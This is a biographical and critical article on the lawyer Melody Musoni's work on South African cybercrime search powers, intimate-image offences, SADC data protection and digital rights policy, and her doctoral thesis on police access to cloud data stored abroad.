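# Melody Musoni: from cyber law in South Africa to digital policy work at ECDPM

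## Law degrees at Wits and first articles on privacy and cybercrime

Melody Musoni is a Zimbabwean lawyer who works on digital policy at the European Centre for Development Policy Management (ECDPM), an independent think tank on relations between Europe and Africa. ECDPM's staff page, *Melody Musoni*, lists her as a policy analyst in its digital economy and governance team, where she writes about African rules on data and artificial intelligence. She came to those subjects through criminal procedure. In 2016 she published an article on how much of a suspect's computer the South African police may read, in which she asked who may access data and on what authority.

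Data protection law governs how organisations and states may collect, use, share and transfer information about identifiable people. South Africa's general statute is the Protection of Personal Information Act 4 of 2013, or POPIA (Musoni's early articles call it POPI). It gives effect to the right to privacy in section 14 of the Constitution and sets eight conditions for lawful "processing", the legal term for almost anything one can do with data. The European Union's equivalent, the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, has applied since 2018, and many later laws elsewhere follow its model. Under both, anyone who processes personal information needs a lawful ground, and the person's consent is one of several.

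South Africa's cybercrime statute came later and took years to pass. In September 2015 the Department of Justice and Constitutional Development published a draft Cybercrimes and Cybersecurity Bill for comment. In its notice, reproduced in UCT Libraries' *Draft Cybercrimes and Cybersecurity Bill* (2015), the department valued cyber-related offences at more than R1 billion a year. A revised Bill went to the National Assembly in 2017. Its cybersecurity clauses were later removed, and it was renamed the Cybercrimes Bill in November 2018. The President signed it in May 2021. The South African Parliament's *Cybercrimes Act, 2020* (2021) creates offences such as hacking, cyber fraud and cyber extortion, and governs how police search for and seize devices and data. Most of it took effect on 1 December 2021. Musoni wrote both of her early articles while the legislation was still a Bill.

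### Wits and the 2013 thesis

Musoni comes from Hurungwe District in Zimbabwe's Mashonaland West Province, according to the acknowledgements of her doctoral thesis, *Legal Challenges of Establishing Jurisdiction over Cloud Data* (2023). She took all her law degrees at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg. Before the doctorate, she completed a bachelor's degree (LLB), a postgraduate diploma and a master's (LLM). *Melody Musoni*, a profile from the LINK Centre, a centre at Wits where she has lectured, lists all three, while ECDPM omits the diploma. PrivCon Nigeria's speaker biography, also titled *Melody Musoni*, describes the master's as a degree in cyberlaw. None of these three sources gives a year for any of the qualifications.

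The only firm date is 2013, the year of Musoni's master's thesis, *Revisiting Cyber Search and Seizure*. She never published it, but she cited it repeatedly three years later in Musoni (2016), *Is Cyber Search and Seizure Under the Cybercrimes and Cybersecurity Bill Consistent ...?*, which retains its main arguments. Some of the article's wording may also come from the thesis, since its web references for WhatsApp and BlackBerry Messenger have access dates from late 2013.

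The thesis dealt with two statutes. The Criminal Procedure Act of 1977 let police seize objects, but lawyers doubted whether it let police search the contents of a computer. The Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2002 provided for "cyber inspectors", officials who could search an information system with a warrant. Musoni argued that this framework set no proper boundaries for a search, although a single device holds far more private material than an ordinary search would turn up. She also thought it was slow, because an inspector who watched a cybercrime happen still had to get a warrant, and police officers without technical skills had to apply to a Director-General for an inspector's help. According to du Toit, in *The Search Warrant Provisions of the Cybercrimes Act* (2022), the cyber inspector provisions never came into operation in practice, which left the police with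 the 1977 Act.

### How much of a computer may the police read?

The 2016 article is a short note in *Obiter*, a South African law journal, on whether the Bill's search powers are consistent with POPIA. POPIA largely exempts the investigation of crime, but only to the extent that other legislation contains adequate safeguards for the personal information involved. Musoni took the Bill to be that other legislation, so the question became whether its safeguards were adequate.

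Musoni began with the Bill's provisions on search warrants. In *Minister of Safety and Security v Van der Merwe* (2011), the Constitutional Court held that a valid warrant must identify the searcher, the offence and the place, and must describe the things sought "with sufficient particularity". This is harder to do for a computer than for a house, because a computer has no obvious equivalent of a room or a drawer. Clause 29 of the Bill allowed an investigator to search any data, device or network identified in the warrant, to the extent that the warrant set out. Musoni objected that the investigator did not have to state where on the device the evidence lay, so an officer with a warrant for a laptop could go through emails, social media profiles and private messages.

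She concluded that there was "no actual limit" to such a search. This goes too far, because the clause left the limit to whoever drew up the warrant, and the *Van der Merwe* rules applied regardless of the Bill. Her sounder point is that the clause would not have helped a magistrate who signed a warrant for "one laptop" to do better.

Musoni proposed that when police cannot name the files they need, the warrant should prescribe a keyword search. Her example is a suspect who has used phishing emails (messages that impersonate somebody else to trick the recipient) to siphon money out of the bank ABSA. The investigator searches the mailbox for the bank's name and opens only the results. The search terms can also be accomplices' names, dates or places, or the warrant can confine the search to messages between certain people in a certain period. Musoni took the idea from an American article of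 1997, and it is dated, because a word search can miss a screenshot and a careful criminal will avoid the word. But it gives the officer a limit that can be followed and checked afterwards.

Musoni next objected to how clause 26 defined "article", the term for a thing that police may search for and seize. Parts (a) and (c) of the definition covered things that were, or were believed "on reasonable grounds" to be, connected with an offence or intended for use in one. Part (b) covered anything that "may afford evidence" of an offence, without requiring reasonable grounds, so it could include almost anything on a phone. Musoni wanted that requirement added to part (b), and warrants issued only if there was reason to believe that the article would provide evidence.

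Clause 32 let police seize and search a device belonging to anyone they arrested, whether for a cybercrime or for "any other offence". Musoni gives the example of a driver arrested for not wearing a seatbelt, whose email the police could then read. In the body of the note, she proposes that officers should only seize the device, and should apply for a warrant if they reasonably believe that it holds evidence of the offence behind the arrest. Her conclusion drops the separate warrant and proposes that both seizure and search should depend on reasonable grounds. This would give the driver a better chance of keeping the phone, but would remove the need for a magistrate to approve a search of the messages on it.

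Musoni thought that only a few of the Bill's provisions infringed privacy unlawfully. She found it too restrictive on urgent searches, because it allowed a search without a warrant only by consent. She argued that an investigator who comes across child pornography or plans for a terrorist attack should be able to seize the device at once and apply for the warrant orally. She added that South Africa should find out whether a foreign state protects personal information by similar principles before sending it there.

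### What Parliament enacted

Parliament came close to her first version on arrests. Under section 33 of the Act, police may take a device from a person they arrest but need a search warrant to access its data. Section 32 provides for the urgent search whose absence had puzzled her, and it goes further than she had proposed. An officer may access the data without a warrant if they reasonably believe that a court would grant one and that there is no time even for an oral application. It is not known whether the drafters had read her note.

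Part (b) of the definition remained, renumbered as (ii) and still without a requirement of reasonable grounds. Du Toit's comparison of the two statutes shows that section 20(b) of the Criminal Procedure Act already covered anything that "may afford evidence", in the same words. The Bill's drafters had therefore carried over an old formula without dropping anything from it. Musoni summarised section 20 in her note but did not remark on the match. Her objection would have been stronger if she had argued that a formula tolerable for searching filing cabinets is too loose for searching phones.

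The gap also matters less than she feared when police apply for a warrant, because section 29 requires the magistrate to find reasonable grounds to believe that an article is in the district or was involved in an offence. It matters more at the roadside, because section 33 applies to devices that count as articles, and under part (ii) a phone counts if it may provide evidence of an offence. The driver without a seatbelt now has some protection for the messages, but police could still seize the phone.

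On particularity, the Act repeats the phrase about the extent set out in the warrant but does not require keywords or file types. It lists searching for, accessing and seizing an article as separate powers. Du Toit concludes from this that police need authority for the data as well as the device, though one warrant can grant both. Officers must give a copy of the warrant and the application to anyone whose rights the search affects, and an officer who deliberately exceeds the warrant commits an offence.

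The best support for Musoni's position is a court judgment, *Oosthuizen v Magistrate, Hermanus*, reported in 2021. The police had a warrant for "all electronic equipment", including phones and laptops. The judge called it "strikingly broad" and held that a warrant must identify the stored material by its connection to the suspected offence and by type, such as invoices or photographs. Musoni had made a similar argument in 2016, using keywords instead of categories, and the judge reached this conclusion without relying on the new Act.

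### Intimate images and the people who forward them

After writing about what the state may do with private data, Musoni turned to its use by former partners in *The Criminalisation of "Revenge Porn" in South Africa* (2019). The paper deals with the publication of sexual images without the consent of the person they show. She used the popular term "revenge porn" loosely for all such cases. Later writers prefer "image-based sexual abuse", since many offenders are motivated by money or amusement rather than revenge.

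Musoni spends much of the article explaining why suing is a poor remedy. A civil case is expensive and draws fresh attention to the picture. The victim may never learn who posted it, or may win against somebody who cannot pay, and damages do not remove the picture from the internet. Copyright law helps victims who took the picture themselves, because the photographer normally owns the copyright, or who paid someone else to take it. It therefore fails if the partner took the picture, a case Musoni does not discuss. Even a victim who owns the copyright has to bring a new claim against every website that copies the image.

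The Protection from Harassment Act of 2011 comes closer because it does not require repeated conduct. But it addresses harm to the complainant. On Musoni's reading, if someone posts a picture without the victim's name on a site that neither the victim nor any acquaintance visits, that is not harassment, even if the posting is wrong.

Clause 16 of the Bill would have made it an offence to unlawfully and intentionally make available, broadcast or distribute an intimate image of someone by computer without that person's consent. The penalty was a fine, up to three years in prison, or both, and the prosecution would not have to prove harm. Musoni welcomed the clause, partly because it also covered images stolen by hackers and so took attention away from the victim's decision to share a picture. She asserted, without offering evidence, that three years was enough to deter people. She also wondered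 whether "image" included video, and decided that the Bill's wide definition of data probably covered it. The Act now refers to a real or simulated depiction "made by any means".

In her view, the Bill's major flaw was that it applied only to the original uploader, so recipients could keep forwarding the picture without criminal consequences. She suggested that a court convicting an offender should make the offender name everyone who had received the image, and should have its order served on them, so that anyone who then shared it would be in contempt of court.

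The clause does not seem to have had this flaw. It began with "any person", and someone who forwards a picture distributes it. Musoni wrote that recipients who kept sharing after such an order would be committing the clause 16 offence as well as contempt, which can only be right if the clause applied to them. Her reason for seeing a flaw seems to have been that people who forward a picture may not know, as the first sender does, that the victim never agreed.

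That makes proof difficult, but intention in South African law includes *dolus eventualis*. Martin (2024) explains this in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse and the Requirement of Motive* as foreseeing that the unlawful circumstance may exist and going ahead anyway. A person who suspects that the woman in the picture did not agree to its being shared, and passes it on regardless, fits that description. The Act makes this clearer, because Parliament replaced "distributes" with "discloses" and defined the word to include sending any person the message or just a link to it.

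In both articles, Musoni also overstated the role of consent in POPIA. In 2016 she wrote that the person concerned must consent before anyone processes the data, and cited section 10, which is about collecting no more than the purpose needs. In 2019 she cited section 11(1)(a) for the rule that processing is lawful only with consent. Consent is the first of several alternatives in section 11(1), which also include performing a contract with the person, meeting a legal obligation, carrying out a public duty and pursuing a legitimate interest. The GDPR has a similar list. She made the same mistake about section 15, where consent is one of several grounds for further use of data.

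Her main arguments are largely unaffected. A police search does not normally depend on the suspect's consent, and the 2016 note relies on the exemption for criminal investigations and its condition about safeguards. Clause 16 had its own consent requirement. But her wider claim that sharing an intimate picture without consent is in itself a breach of POPIA does not hold. The statute does not apply to purely personal or household activity, and a court would first have to decide whether a jilted partner's message falls under that exclusion.

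Musoni's article describes a delictual claim (a civil suit over a wrong) as the only recourse victims had before the Bill. It does not discuss *crimen injuria*, the common-law crime of seriously and intentionally violating another person's dignity or privacy. In *Mixing old and new wisdom for the protection of image-based sexual abuse victims*, Martin (2022) agrees with Musoni that criminal law serves these victims better than private claims do, but judges the enacted protection adequate when three offences are taken together: section 16 of the Cybercrimes Act, section 18F of the amended films legislation, and *crimen injuria* for cases that the other two do not cover or that deserve a heavier sentence.

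Section 18F, in force since March 2022, is the narrower of the two new offences because it requires an intention to harm the victim. Martin reads this as a requirement of motive, which section 16 lacks, and therefore expects prosecutors to prefer section 16. Someone who sends a picture to a group chat as a joke may well be guilty under section 16 but not under section 18F.

Martin also counts the protection orders in the new laws in their favour, but Musoni's worry about recipients has more force here. Section 20 of the Cybercrimes Act allows a court to forbid any person to disclose the image further while the criminal case is pending, and section 22 requires the court, on conviction, to make orders that can extend to other people's copies. The commencement notice, published on 30 November 2021, brought section 16 into force from the next day, but not sections 20 and 22. Without them, a victim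 who wants an order during the prosecution has to use other laws, such as the Protection from Harassment Act, with the limits that Musoni described.

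## Legal practice, teaching and data protection work for SADC

By 2021, when the President signed the Cybercrimes Act, Musoni was a legal consultant at Phukubje Pierce Masithela Attorneys (PPM), a South African law firm. Chambers, a guide that ranks lawyers, lists Lucien Pierce, one of the firm's directors, for his work on IT regulation and notes cybersecurity and data protection as strengths. Pierce has represented South Africa's communications regulator and China Telecom, according to *Panel of experts*, the legal publisher Juta's page introducing its POPIA panellists.

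The South African newspaper *Mail & Guardian* named Musoni one of its 200 Young South Africans in 2021. In the accompanying profile, *Melody Musoni, 33*, Makgetla reports that Musoni saw the law as less about court cases than about understanding information technology and drafting contracts for the people who use it. Musoni hoped that internet access would become a basic human right, and that everyone would have it along with good digital literacy. Three years later, she proposed making internet access a basic human right in law across the region.

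None of Musoni's biographies calls her an attorney, a title South African lawyers gain by formal admission. Juta uses the title for several other panellists but not for her. The biographies also differ on how long she practised. ECDPM's staff page gives a decade in legal practice and academia combined, while the University of Oxford's interview with her gives more than a decade in practice alone.

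In January 2022 Musoni was due to speak about avoiding sanctions under POPIA at PrivSec South Africa, a privacy and security event. According to the event's speaker page, she was a senior legal consultant at PPM who specialised in cybersecurity, data privacy and technology law, and had recently contributed a chapter on data protection to the *International Comparative Legal Guide*.

She also taught part-time on the LINK Centre's certificate course in Cybersecurity Professional Practice and Leadership. Wits University designed the course to give future chief information security officers a grounding in policy, standards and law as well as security technology. According to Juta, Musoni lectured on data protection. Her LINK Centre profile says she also belonged to a team setting up a research platform on "digital diplomacy".

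### At the SADC Secretariat

The Southern African Development Community (SADC) is a bloc of 16 states that works towards regional integration and poverty reduction. Musoni worked at its Secretariat in Gaborone, Botswana, which runs its programmes, as "Senior Expert: Data Protection". ECDPM adds "advisor" to the title. The fullest description of the job, from Juta, says only that she was contributing to the implementation of the Secretariat's data protection policies, processes and procedures. The Oxford interview mentions help with "data protection and compliance programs". The job therefore seems to have concerned how the Secretariat itself handles personal data, more than the laws of the member states.

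No biography gives dates for Musoni's SADC post. She was still at PPM in January 2022, and an ECDPM notice shows that she was working there by April 2023, so she probably worked for SADC at some point in between. Juta's undated page fits this, because it mentions SADC and the LINK Centre but not the law firm. But she may have begun the SADC work before leaving PPM, since a consultant can work for two clients at once.

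The Secretariat needed this expertise partly because of European funding. The EU checks an outside organisation's systems in a "pillar assessment" before funding it or signing certain agreements with it, and Pillar 9 covers personal data. The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to international organisations, so European partners want some assurance that the data will be protected before they share it.

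SADC (2023) reported that Deloitte had audited the Secretariat against Pillar 9 for the period from November 2021 to October 2022 and found it fully compliant. The Secretariat had put some of the basics in place only during that period. SADC's Council of Ministers approved its data protection policy in March 2022. The Secretariat also trained all its staff, formed a privacy team and set up mechanisms for sending data to third parties. The EU paid for the project.

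SADC's headline was that the Secretariat "fully complies with international best practices", but an audit against one EU criterion cannot establish that. The audit also did not cover how SADC's 16 member governments treat their citizens' data.

Musoni was probably at the Secretariat while some of this work was under way, and it is the kind of work Juta attributes to her. But the statement does not name her, and there is no evidence of how much of the programme, if any, she worked on. SADC's privacy notice lists two other people as the Secretariat's data protection officer and deputy.

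SADC was also revising its model law on data protection, a template for national legislation. The bloc had produced model laws on data protection, cybercrime and electronic commerce in 2012, with support from the International Telecommunication Union and the European Commission. The Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA) points out that a model law is not enforceable, so each government decides whether and how to use it.

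In February 2022 the SADC Secretariat advertised for one consultant to modernise its data protection model law, offering at most US$9,000, including expenses (SADC 2022, *Consultancy for Revision and Modernisation of the SADC Data Protection Model Law*). Someone had finished the work by late 2024, when the German development agency GIZ described the text as modernised in *Consultancy to assist the SADC Secretariat*. Neither document names that person, and Musoni's biographies do not credit her with the work.

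### The 2024 paper on digital rights

After moving to ECDPM, Musoni criticised SADC's digital plans in *Futures of Digital Rights in SADC* (2024). She wrote the paper with Litha Mzinyati, who was a master's student in international relations, and Deon Cloete, who heads the futures programme at the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), the think tank that published it in August 2024. They argue that SADC sets out its plans mainly in economic terms and neglects human rights. They use "digital rights" to mean human rights as people exercise them online, such as privacy and free expression, together with newer ones such as a right to internet access.

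Their main evidence is SADC's development plan for 2020 to 2030, which makes communications infrastructure a priority and has little on rights. They acknowledge that it supports digital skills and access. SADC's own summary of the plan would have helped their argument, because it lists the regulation of "fake news" on social media under the monitoring of security threats.

They then describe what governments in the region have done. Zimbabwe disrupted the internet for three days in 2019 after protests over fuel prices, and Zambia blocked social media for 48 hours around its 2021 election. Malawi's law lets the government restrict access to protect public order or national security. Botswana reportedly bought Israeli surveillance technology and used it on its citizens. In South Africa, the Constitutional Court struck down parts of the interception law in 2021 because the law lacked safeguards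 for handling intercepted data and did not require the state to tell people afterwards that it had listened in.

These cases show that rights are under threat, but they do not prove the claim in Musoni and colleagues' abstract that SADC's economic framing is the cause. A government that cuts the internet to stop a protest has a political motive, as they note, and would have had it whatever the regional plan contained. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that, if the plan contains no commitments on rights, citizens and neighbouring states cannot use it to hold a government to account.

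The paper also contains at least one factual slip. Musoni and colleagues write that South Africa's data protection regulator "sued" the police for sharing rape victims' personal information, but the press statement they cite announces an assessment of possible POPIA violations, not a lawsuit.

They also consider the single digital market planned under the African Continental Free Trade Area. By their count, 18 African countries had no data protection law as of October 2023. Data that leaves a SADC country for one of these may lose its legal protection, and companies there could exploit the gap. They also worry that gay and transgender people could face surveillance and abuse from countries that do not recognise their rights. They note that SADC had no regional AI framework and that most of its members had no national AI policy.

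### The experts' futures

For the second half of the paper, Musoni and colleagues held a workshop with digital governance experts, using the Three Horizons Framework. Horizon 1 is the present system, which is failing. Horizon 3 is the future participants would prefer, here set in 2035. Horizon 2 is the transition between them, when new ideas compete. Participants sort these ideas into "sustained" innovations, which prolong the present system, and "transformative" ones, which lead out of it. They also look for "seeds", existing fringe projects that could grow into the preferred future.

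The sustained innovations included a small cut in data prices through virtual operators and a human rights approach in the data protection model law. The transformative ones included wider use of encrypted messaging and more say for citizens over how others use their data. Free devices for people who cannot afford them appear under both headings, so the two categories overlap. The seeds included the African Union's data policy framework and a scheme in South Africa's Western Cape that lets internet providers sell access commercially if they offer free or cheap Wi-Fi in poor areas.

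The experts imagined a 2035 in which everyone has meaningful internet access, internet shutdowns have ended and states have harmonised their data laws. In that future, the law treats personal data as part of human autonomy rather than as property that a company can own. Another idea from the workshop, that citizens should automatically become shareholders in companies that profit from their data, fits badly with this principle because it treats data as something to exchange for a stake.

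The paper closes this part with "The Digital Renaissance", a story that looks back on the troubles of 2023 from a better future. In it, researchers get funding, some governments adopt privacy-focused software, encryption spreads, and SADC takes on new values. Musoni and colleagues say the story is not a forecast. But it is their only scenario, and it does not explain the hardest step, why a government that finds shutdowns useful would give them up. They also do not report how many experts took part or how they chose them, so the visions are best read as a list of aims from people in the field.

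### What the paper asks for

The recommendations are for SADC to discuss a regional strategy or policy on digital rights and to build its next development plan, for 2030 to 2040, around human rights. States should assess how a technology would affect rights before they adopt it, and make named regulators responsible for acting on abuses. They should prohibit state-ordered shutdowns unless these are necessary, proportionate and subject to judicial oversight.

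Two proposals go back to Musoni's earlier work. The first would require the authorities to get a judge's approval before intercepting communications, which extends her 2016 concern with who authorises the search of a device. The second is the right to internet access she had spoken of in the *Mail & Guardian*. States could write it into the constitution or pass a statute that sets out what government must do to achieve it over time. The statute option matters because a right to the internet alone would do little for someone who cannot pay for it. The paper cites data prices of about $10 a gigabyte in Namibia and Eswatini, compared with $2 in Mozambique.

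Musoni and colleagues take a less settled position on disinformation. They criticise governments that use laws against false statements to punish their opponents, yet they want states to work with platforms against disinformation. Workshop participants also wanted SADC to agree on a definition of false news, which could restrain a government or help it punish opponents, depending on who applies it.

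### SADC's record before and since

SADC had already written down much of what Musoni and colleagues call for in their paper. *The SADC Digital Transformation Strategy and Action Plan* (SADC, 2022), a draft that went to ministers in 2023, calls access to quality broadband a right and says that governments "should refrain from internet shutdowns". It commits members to the same human rights online as offline and sets a target for all of them to have digital rights frameworks by 2030. In it, SADC also acknowledges that restrictive cyber laws in the region have had a "chilling effect" on online journalism. Musoni and colleagues discuss the African Union's digital strategy but not this one, so their complaint that SADC has not been very proactive on digital rights is too strong.

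The strategy also gives them some support. Its chapter on law is about "enabling" digitalisation, and it measures progress on digital rights by a country's score in the Ibrahim Index of African Governance, with a target of 48.8. This is a general index of how well a country is run, so a government could reach the target and still cut the internet on election day.

SADC members have made the most progress on data protection. SARDC's *41st Summit Brochure*, published for the 2021 SADC summit, counted eight states with data protection laws. Musoni and colleagues counted 12 in October 2023 in their SAIIA paper, and GIZ's *Support to SADC Secretariat in developing the SADC Regional Data Strategy and Action Plan* (2025) lists 13. The GIZ list differs slightly from the SAIIA one because it includes Namibia, which had only a draft law in the SAIIA paper, and omits the Democratic Republic of Congo,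 which that paper counted. The number of states with laws has risen, but most of the increase came before the SAIIA paper.

GIZ also planned for consultants to write a regional data strategy between July and December 2025, in consultation with civil society and marginalised groups. The strategy was to be based on the African Union framework that workshop participants had admired. According to an opinion piece in the Zimbabwe Independent, *Regional data protection hub critical for Zimbabwe*, SADC has proposed that Zimbabwe host a regional centre to train data protection officers. ITWeb's *SADC puts spotlight on AI data governance* reports that officials at a 2026 workshop in Harare discussed common rules on data as a basis for AI.

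All of this makes data protection more uniform, as the paper recommended, but does much less to protect free expression or limit surveillance. Zimbabwe is a partial exception. Its government has told parliament that it is aligning its cyber and data protection rules with a resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, according to NewsDay's *Zim aligns cyber law with African Digital Rights framework*.

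SADC's ministers have mostly focused on infrastructure and security. In early 2025 they discussed a shared satellite system, internet exchange points and an emergency telecommunications plan (TechAfrica News, 2025). The SADC Parliamentary Forum's *Motion on Strengthening Cybersecurity* (2025) mentions the three model laws but focuses on how weak infrastructure and poor enforcement let cybercriminals escape prosecution. SADC's (2026) account of a ministers' meeting in Bulawayo that June reports steady progress on the digital strategy and interest in the "responsible adoption" of AI for planning and public services. It lists broadband, satellites and cybersecurity on the agenda but does not mention digital rights.

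Shutdowns have continued too. Mozambique restricted mobile internet during the protests that followed its October 2024 election, and Tanzania cut internet access nationwide during its election a year later. The strategy opposes shutdowns but did not prevent either one, and as a policy document it gives SADC no way to penalise a member that ignores it.

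## The doctoral thesis on police access to data stored abroad

Musoni was already working at ECDPM when she completed her doctorate at Wits in May 2023, under the law professor Jonathan Klaaren. The degree fulfilled a promise to reach the highest qualification, which she says in the acknowledgements she made as a girl in rural Zimbabwe. In 2016 she had asked how much of a suspect's computer the police may read, and in the thesis she asks what they may do when the files are on someone else's computer in another country.

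Musoni asks what problems of jurisdiction cloud computing causes in cybercrime investigations, how states should decide which rules apply to data stored elsewhere, and whether South Africa's criminal laws deal with these problems adequately. She works from statutes, judgments, policies and scholarship, and compares South African law with foreign law and treaties. She does not interview police or prosecutors, so the thesis has no evidence of how often South African investigations stall because data is stored abroad. She leaves out the risk that police will damage or alter electronic evidence, and discusses the procedures for international cooperation only briefly, although her proposals depend on them.

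### One suspect, several countries

Suppose South African police suspect a man in Johannesburg of defrauding people in the city and want the files in his online storage account. The provider is American, and its servers are in Ireland and Singapore.

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make law, which Parliament used when it made cyber fraud an offence. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the power of the courts to hear a case. Section 24 of the Cybercrimes Act grants it broadly, including over some offences committed abroad against South Africans. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to carry out the law by compulsion, such as through searches or arrests, and it normally ends at the border. South Africa can therefore outlaw the fraud and try the man for it without having the right to collect evidence abroad. Musoni compares this to a murder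 in which the killer hides the weapon in another country. The police have jurisdiction over the crime but must ask the other country for the weapon.

The comparison is limited because an officer does not have to travel to open a file. An officer holding the man's unlocked phone can read a document stored in Dublin in seconds without realising that it is stored there. Musoni asks how likely an officer in a remote village in Limpopo would be to think about jurisdiction before opening a suspect's iCloud files.

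The obvious rule, that police need permission from the state where data is stored, is hard to apply because providers split files across several machines, so one part may be in Ireland and another in Singapore. Providers also keep copies in other data centres in case one fails, which gives more than one state a claim to the same file. Their software moves data to save money or keep it available. If Ireland takes months to agree to a request, the file may have left by then, and the police have to start again with another government.

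Encryption causes a different difficulty because it mainly hides what a file contains, though Musoni writes that it can prevent police from finding out where data is. Tools such as virtual private networks and the Tor network hide where a user is. If the suspect encrypted his files and only he has the key, police with Ireland's permission will get files that even the provider cannot read.

Musoni reports that the legal scholars Bert-Jaap Koops and Morag Goodwin thought lawyers had greatly exaggerated the impossibility of locating cloud data. A provider's systems can reassemble a file whenever the customer opens it, so they must be able to find the pieces. But the police depend on the provider to tell them where the pieces are.

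### Whose consent do the police need?

Koops and Goodwin nevertheless argued in their 2014 paper on cross-border investigations that a state needs the express consent of any other affected state to enforce its law outside its own territory. According to Musoni, Dan Svantesson, who writes on internet jurisdiction, considers this view overzealous.

The strict view goes back to the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international custom or a treaty permits it. Musoni argues that the judgment leaves room for new rules because it allows enforcement abroad in "exceptional circumstances". She argues that the rise of the internet and cloud computing is such a circumstance.

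This argument fails because those words come from a commentary by Teresa Scassa and Robert Currie, not from the court. She cites the commentary in her footnote, but her quotation merges it with the judgment. The court required a rule that permits the enforcement, so a new technology does not meet the requirement.

A better argument for relaxing the requirement is that states do not always insist on it. Musoni describes a child pornography case in which Dutch police took data from American servers without asking. When they told the US authorities afterwards, the authorities did not object. But she also describes how the FBI lured two Russian hackers to the United States with a fake job interview, recorded their passwords and downloaded files from computers in Russia. Russia opened a criminal case against the agents. Because state practice is so inconsistent, it is hard to say that a new custom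 has formed.

Belgium took a different approach in a 2007 fraud investigation, when its authorities ordered Yahoo!, which had no office there, to identify the users of certain email accounts. Yahoo! refused, and a court fined it €55,000, plus €10,000 for each further day it didn't comply. Belgium's highest court upheld the conviction in 2015, reasoning that Yahoo! did business with Belgian consumers and that the authorities would receive the data in Belgium, so nobody had to act abroad.

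The United States relies on its control over the provider. When the FBI sought emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin, an appeals court held that an American warrant did not cover them. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored.

These approaches give different answers in the Johannesburg case. If the location of the data decides, South Africa must ask Ireland and Singapore for the files. Under the Belgian approach, it can order the provider to hand them over because the provider does business with South Africans. If control over the provider decides, the United States has the strongest claim, although the suspect, the victims and the crime are all in South Africa.

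Musoni objects to the Belgian approach because it would let any government read data stored anywhere, regardless of the privacy law there. She objects to the American approach because a country like South Africa could rarely use it, since most large providers are American.

She understates this second problem when she writes that American police cannot use the CLOUD Act to obtain the data of people who are neither US citizens nor residents. The Act does not exempt these people. It gives a provider a special ground for challenging an order about a foreign customer, but only if disclosure would also risk breaking the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. American police could therefore obtain the Johannesburg files more easily than South African police could.

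### What South African law allows

Section 28 of the Cybercrimes Act lets police search for, access or seize an article "within the Republic". Section 29 lets them use passwords and decryption keys under a warrant. Musoni points out that these provisions do not distinguish between a device and the data it can access. A phone in Johannesburg is clearly within the Republic, but the Act does not settle whether all the data its owner can access with it is too.

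In places she goes further and concludes that South African law permits police to take data from foreign servers, since nothing in it forbids them. The absence of a prohibition is a weak basis for a power to act in another country, and the wording of section 28 suggests that police have no such power. Section 45 lets police use publicly available data wherever it is, which also suggests that Parliament would have said so if it had meant section 28 to apply abroad.

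Musoni is more convincing when she calls the law unclear and worries about what police will do in the meantime. No South African court had decided how far such a warrant reaches. In *S v Miller*, a judge compared the contents of seized phones to those of a diary or photograph album. Musoni criticises the comparison because a phone also gives access to accounts whose contents are stored elsewhere.

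She proposes that the Act require police to check with the person in control of the data whether it is in South Africa. If it is not, they should use the Act's procedures for requesting data from another state. Finding a password during a search should not entitle them to access a server abroad. The government could put this into regulations or the police's operating procedures without amending the Act.

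The rule would be clear, but the person police ask may not be able to answer. As Musoni explains earlier in the thesis, most cloud users do not know where their data is. It would be better to ask the provider, and the rule should also specify what happens if the provider does not know either.

### New principles or the old rule?

In her abstract, Musoni argues that principles based on territory are not sufficient for cloud data and that states should reformulate them. In the fourth chapter, however, she concludes that states will not agree on new principles, and she supports the location of the data as the realistic basis for jurisdiction. She also thinks this basis protects people, because a journalist or an opposition party can store evidence of abuses abroad, where their own government cannot take it without asking.

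She proposes this rule with some exceptions. Police should first be able to order a provider to preserve data, so that nobody can delete, alter or move it. If they only want subscriber information, which identifies the account holder, the provider should hand it over wherever it is stored. If they want content, such as messages or documents, they should apply for mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state obtains evidence for another. Musoni also recommends better cooperation between states, closer work between police and cybersecurity experts, changes to the wording of statutes, and a United Nations treaty on cybercrime.

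Preservation is the most useful of these ideas. In the Johannesburg case, it would stop the files from moving while the police found out whom to ask. The Cybercrimes Act already allows a designated police official to order preservation for 21 days, though Musoni doubts whether such an order binds a company with no presence in South Africa.

For content, her scheme answers the sovereignty objection because the other state has to agree. But the police then have to use the slow procedure that made them want direct access, and may need to go through it twice if the fragments are in two countries.

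Her answer is weaker on subscriber information, where she argues that disclosure is not a serious invasion of privacy. That may satisfy the suspect, but Ireland's complaint would be that South Africa had given an order to a company on Irish territory. The privacy argument is also doubtful for the people she most wants to protect, since a name is the most dangerous thing police could learn about an anonymous whistleblower.

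A treaty would deal with Ireland's complaint, because states that join it consent in advance to certain orders. Her scheme therefore relies mainly on cooperation. It also adds a modest new principle, that the rule should depend on the kind of data as well as its location.

Musoni also wants lawmakers to use technical design as a form of regulation, an idea lawyers know as "code is law". A system's design can allow or prevent conduct as effectively as a statute can. For example, a provider could keep each customer's files in a single country and record which one, which would make a rule based on location much easier to apply.

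It would leave open whether the state has to consent, and it would let the company choose which state that is. This is hard to reconcile with her complaint that the big technology companies already have "quasi sovereign power" through the data they control. If governments wanted a say, they would have to pass laws about where companies keep data, which leads to data localisation.

### Keeping copies at home

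In 2021, South Africa's communications department published a draft National Data and Cloud Policy. It proposed that companies keep copies of personal data in the country for law enforcement, and that data from critical infrastructure not leave the country. It also declared data generated in South Africa to be the country's property, even if a foreign company generated it.

Musoni commends the requirement for local copies, and her reasons are the best argument for localisation. With a copy in South Africa, the police could take an ordinary warrant to a local data centre instead of asking Ireland and waiting for an answer. The provider could not object that the data was abroad or on the move. She adds that governments that cannot get evidence lawfully may resort to hacking or to intimidating a company's local staff. A local copy would give them less reason to do either.

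Musoni was more sceptical of data localisation the following year in *The Role of Data Localisation in Cybercrime Investigations* (Musoni, 2024), a book chapter that draws on the thesis. She discusses localisation measures across Africa, questions whether they are effective against cybercrime, and suggests other ways for police to obtain evidence. In the thesis, she had already agreed with critics who say that more state control over data does little for cybersecurity, and had warned that local storage could make it easier for a government to spy on its residents.

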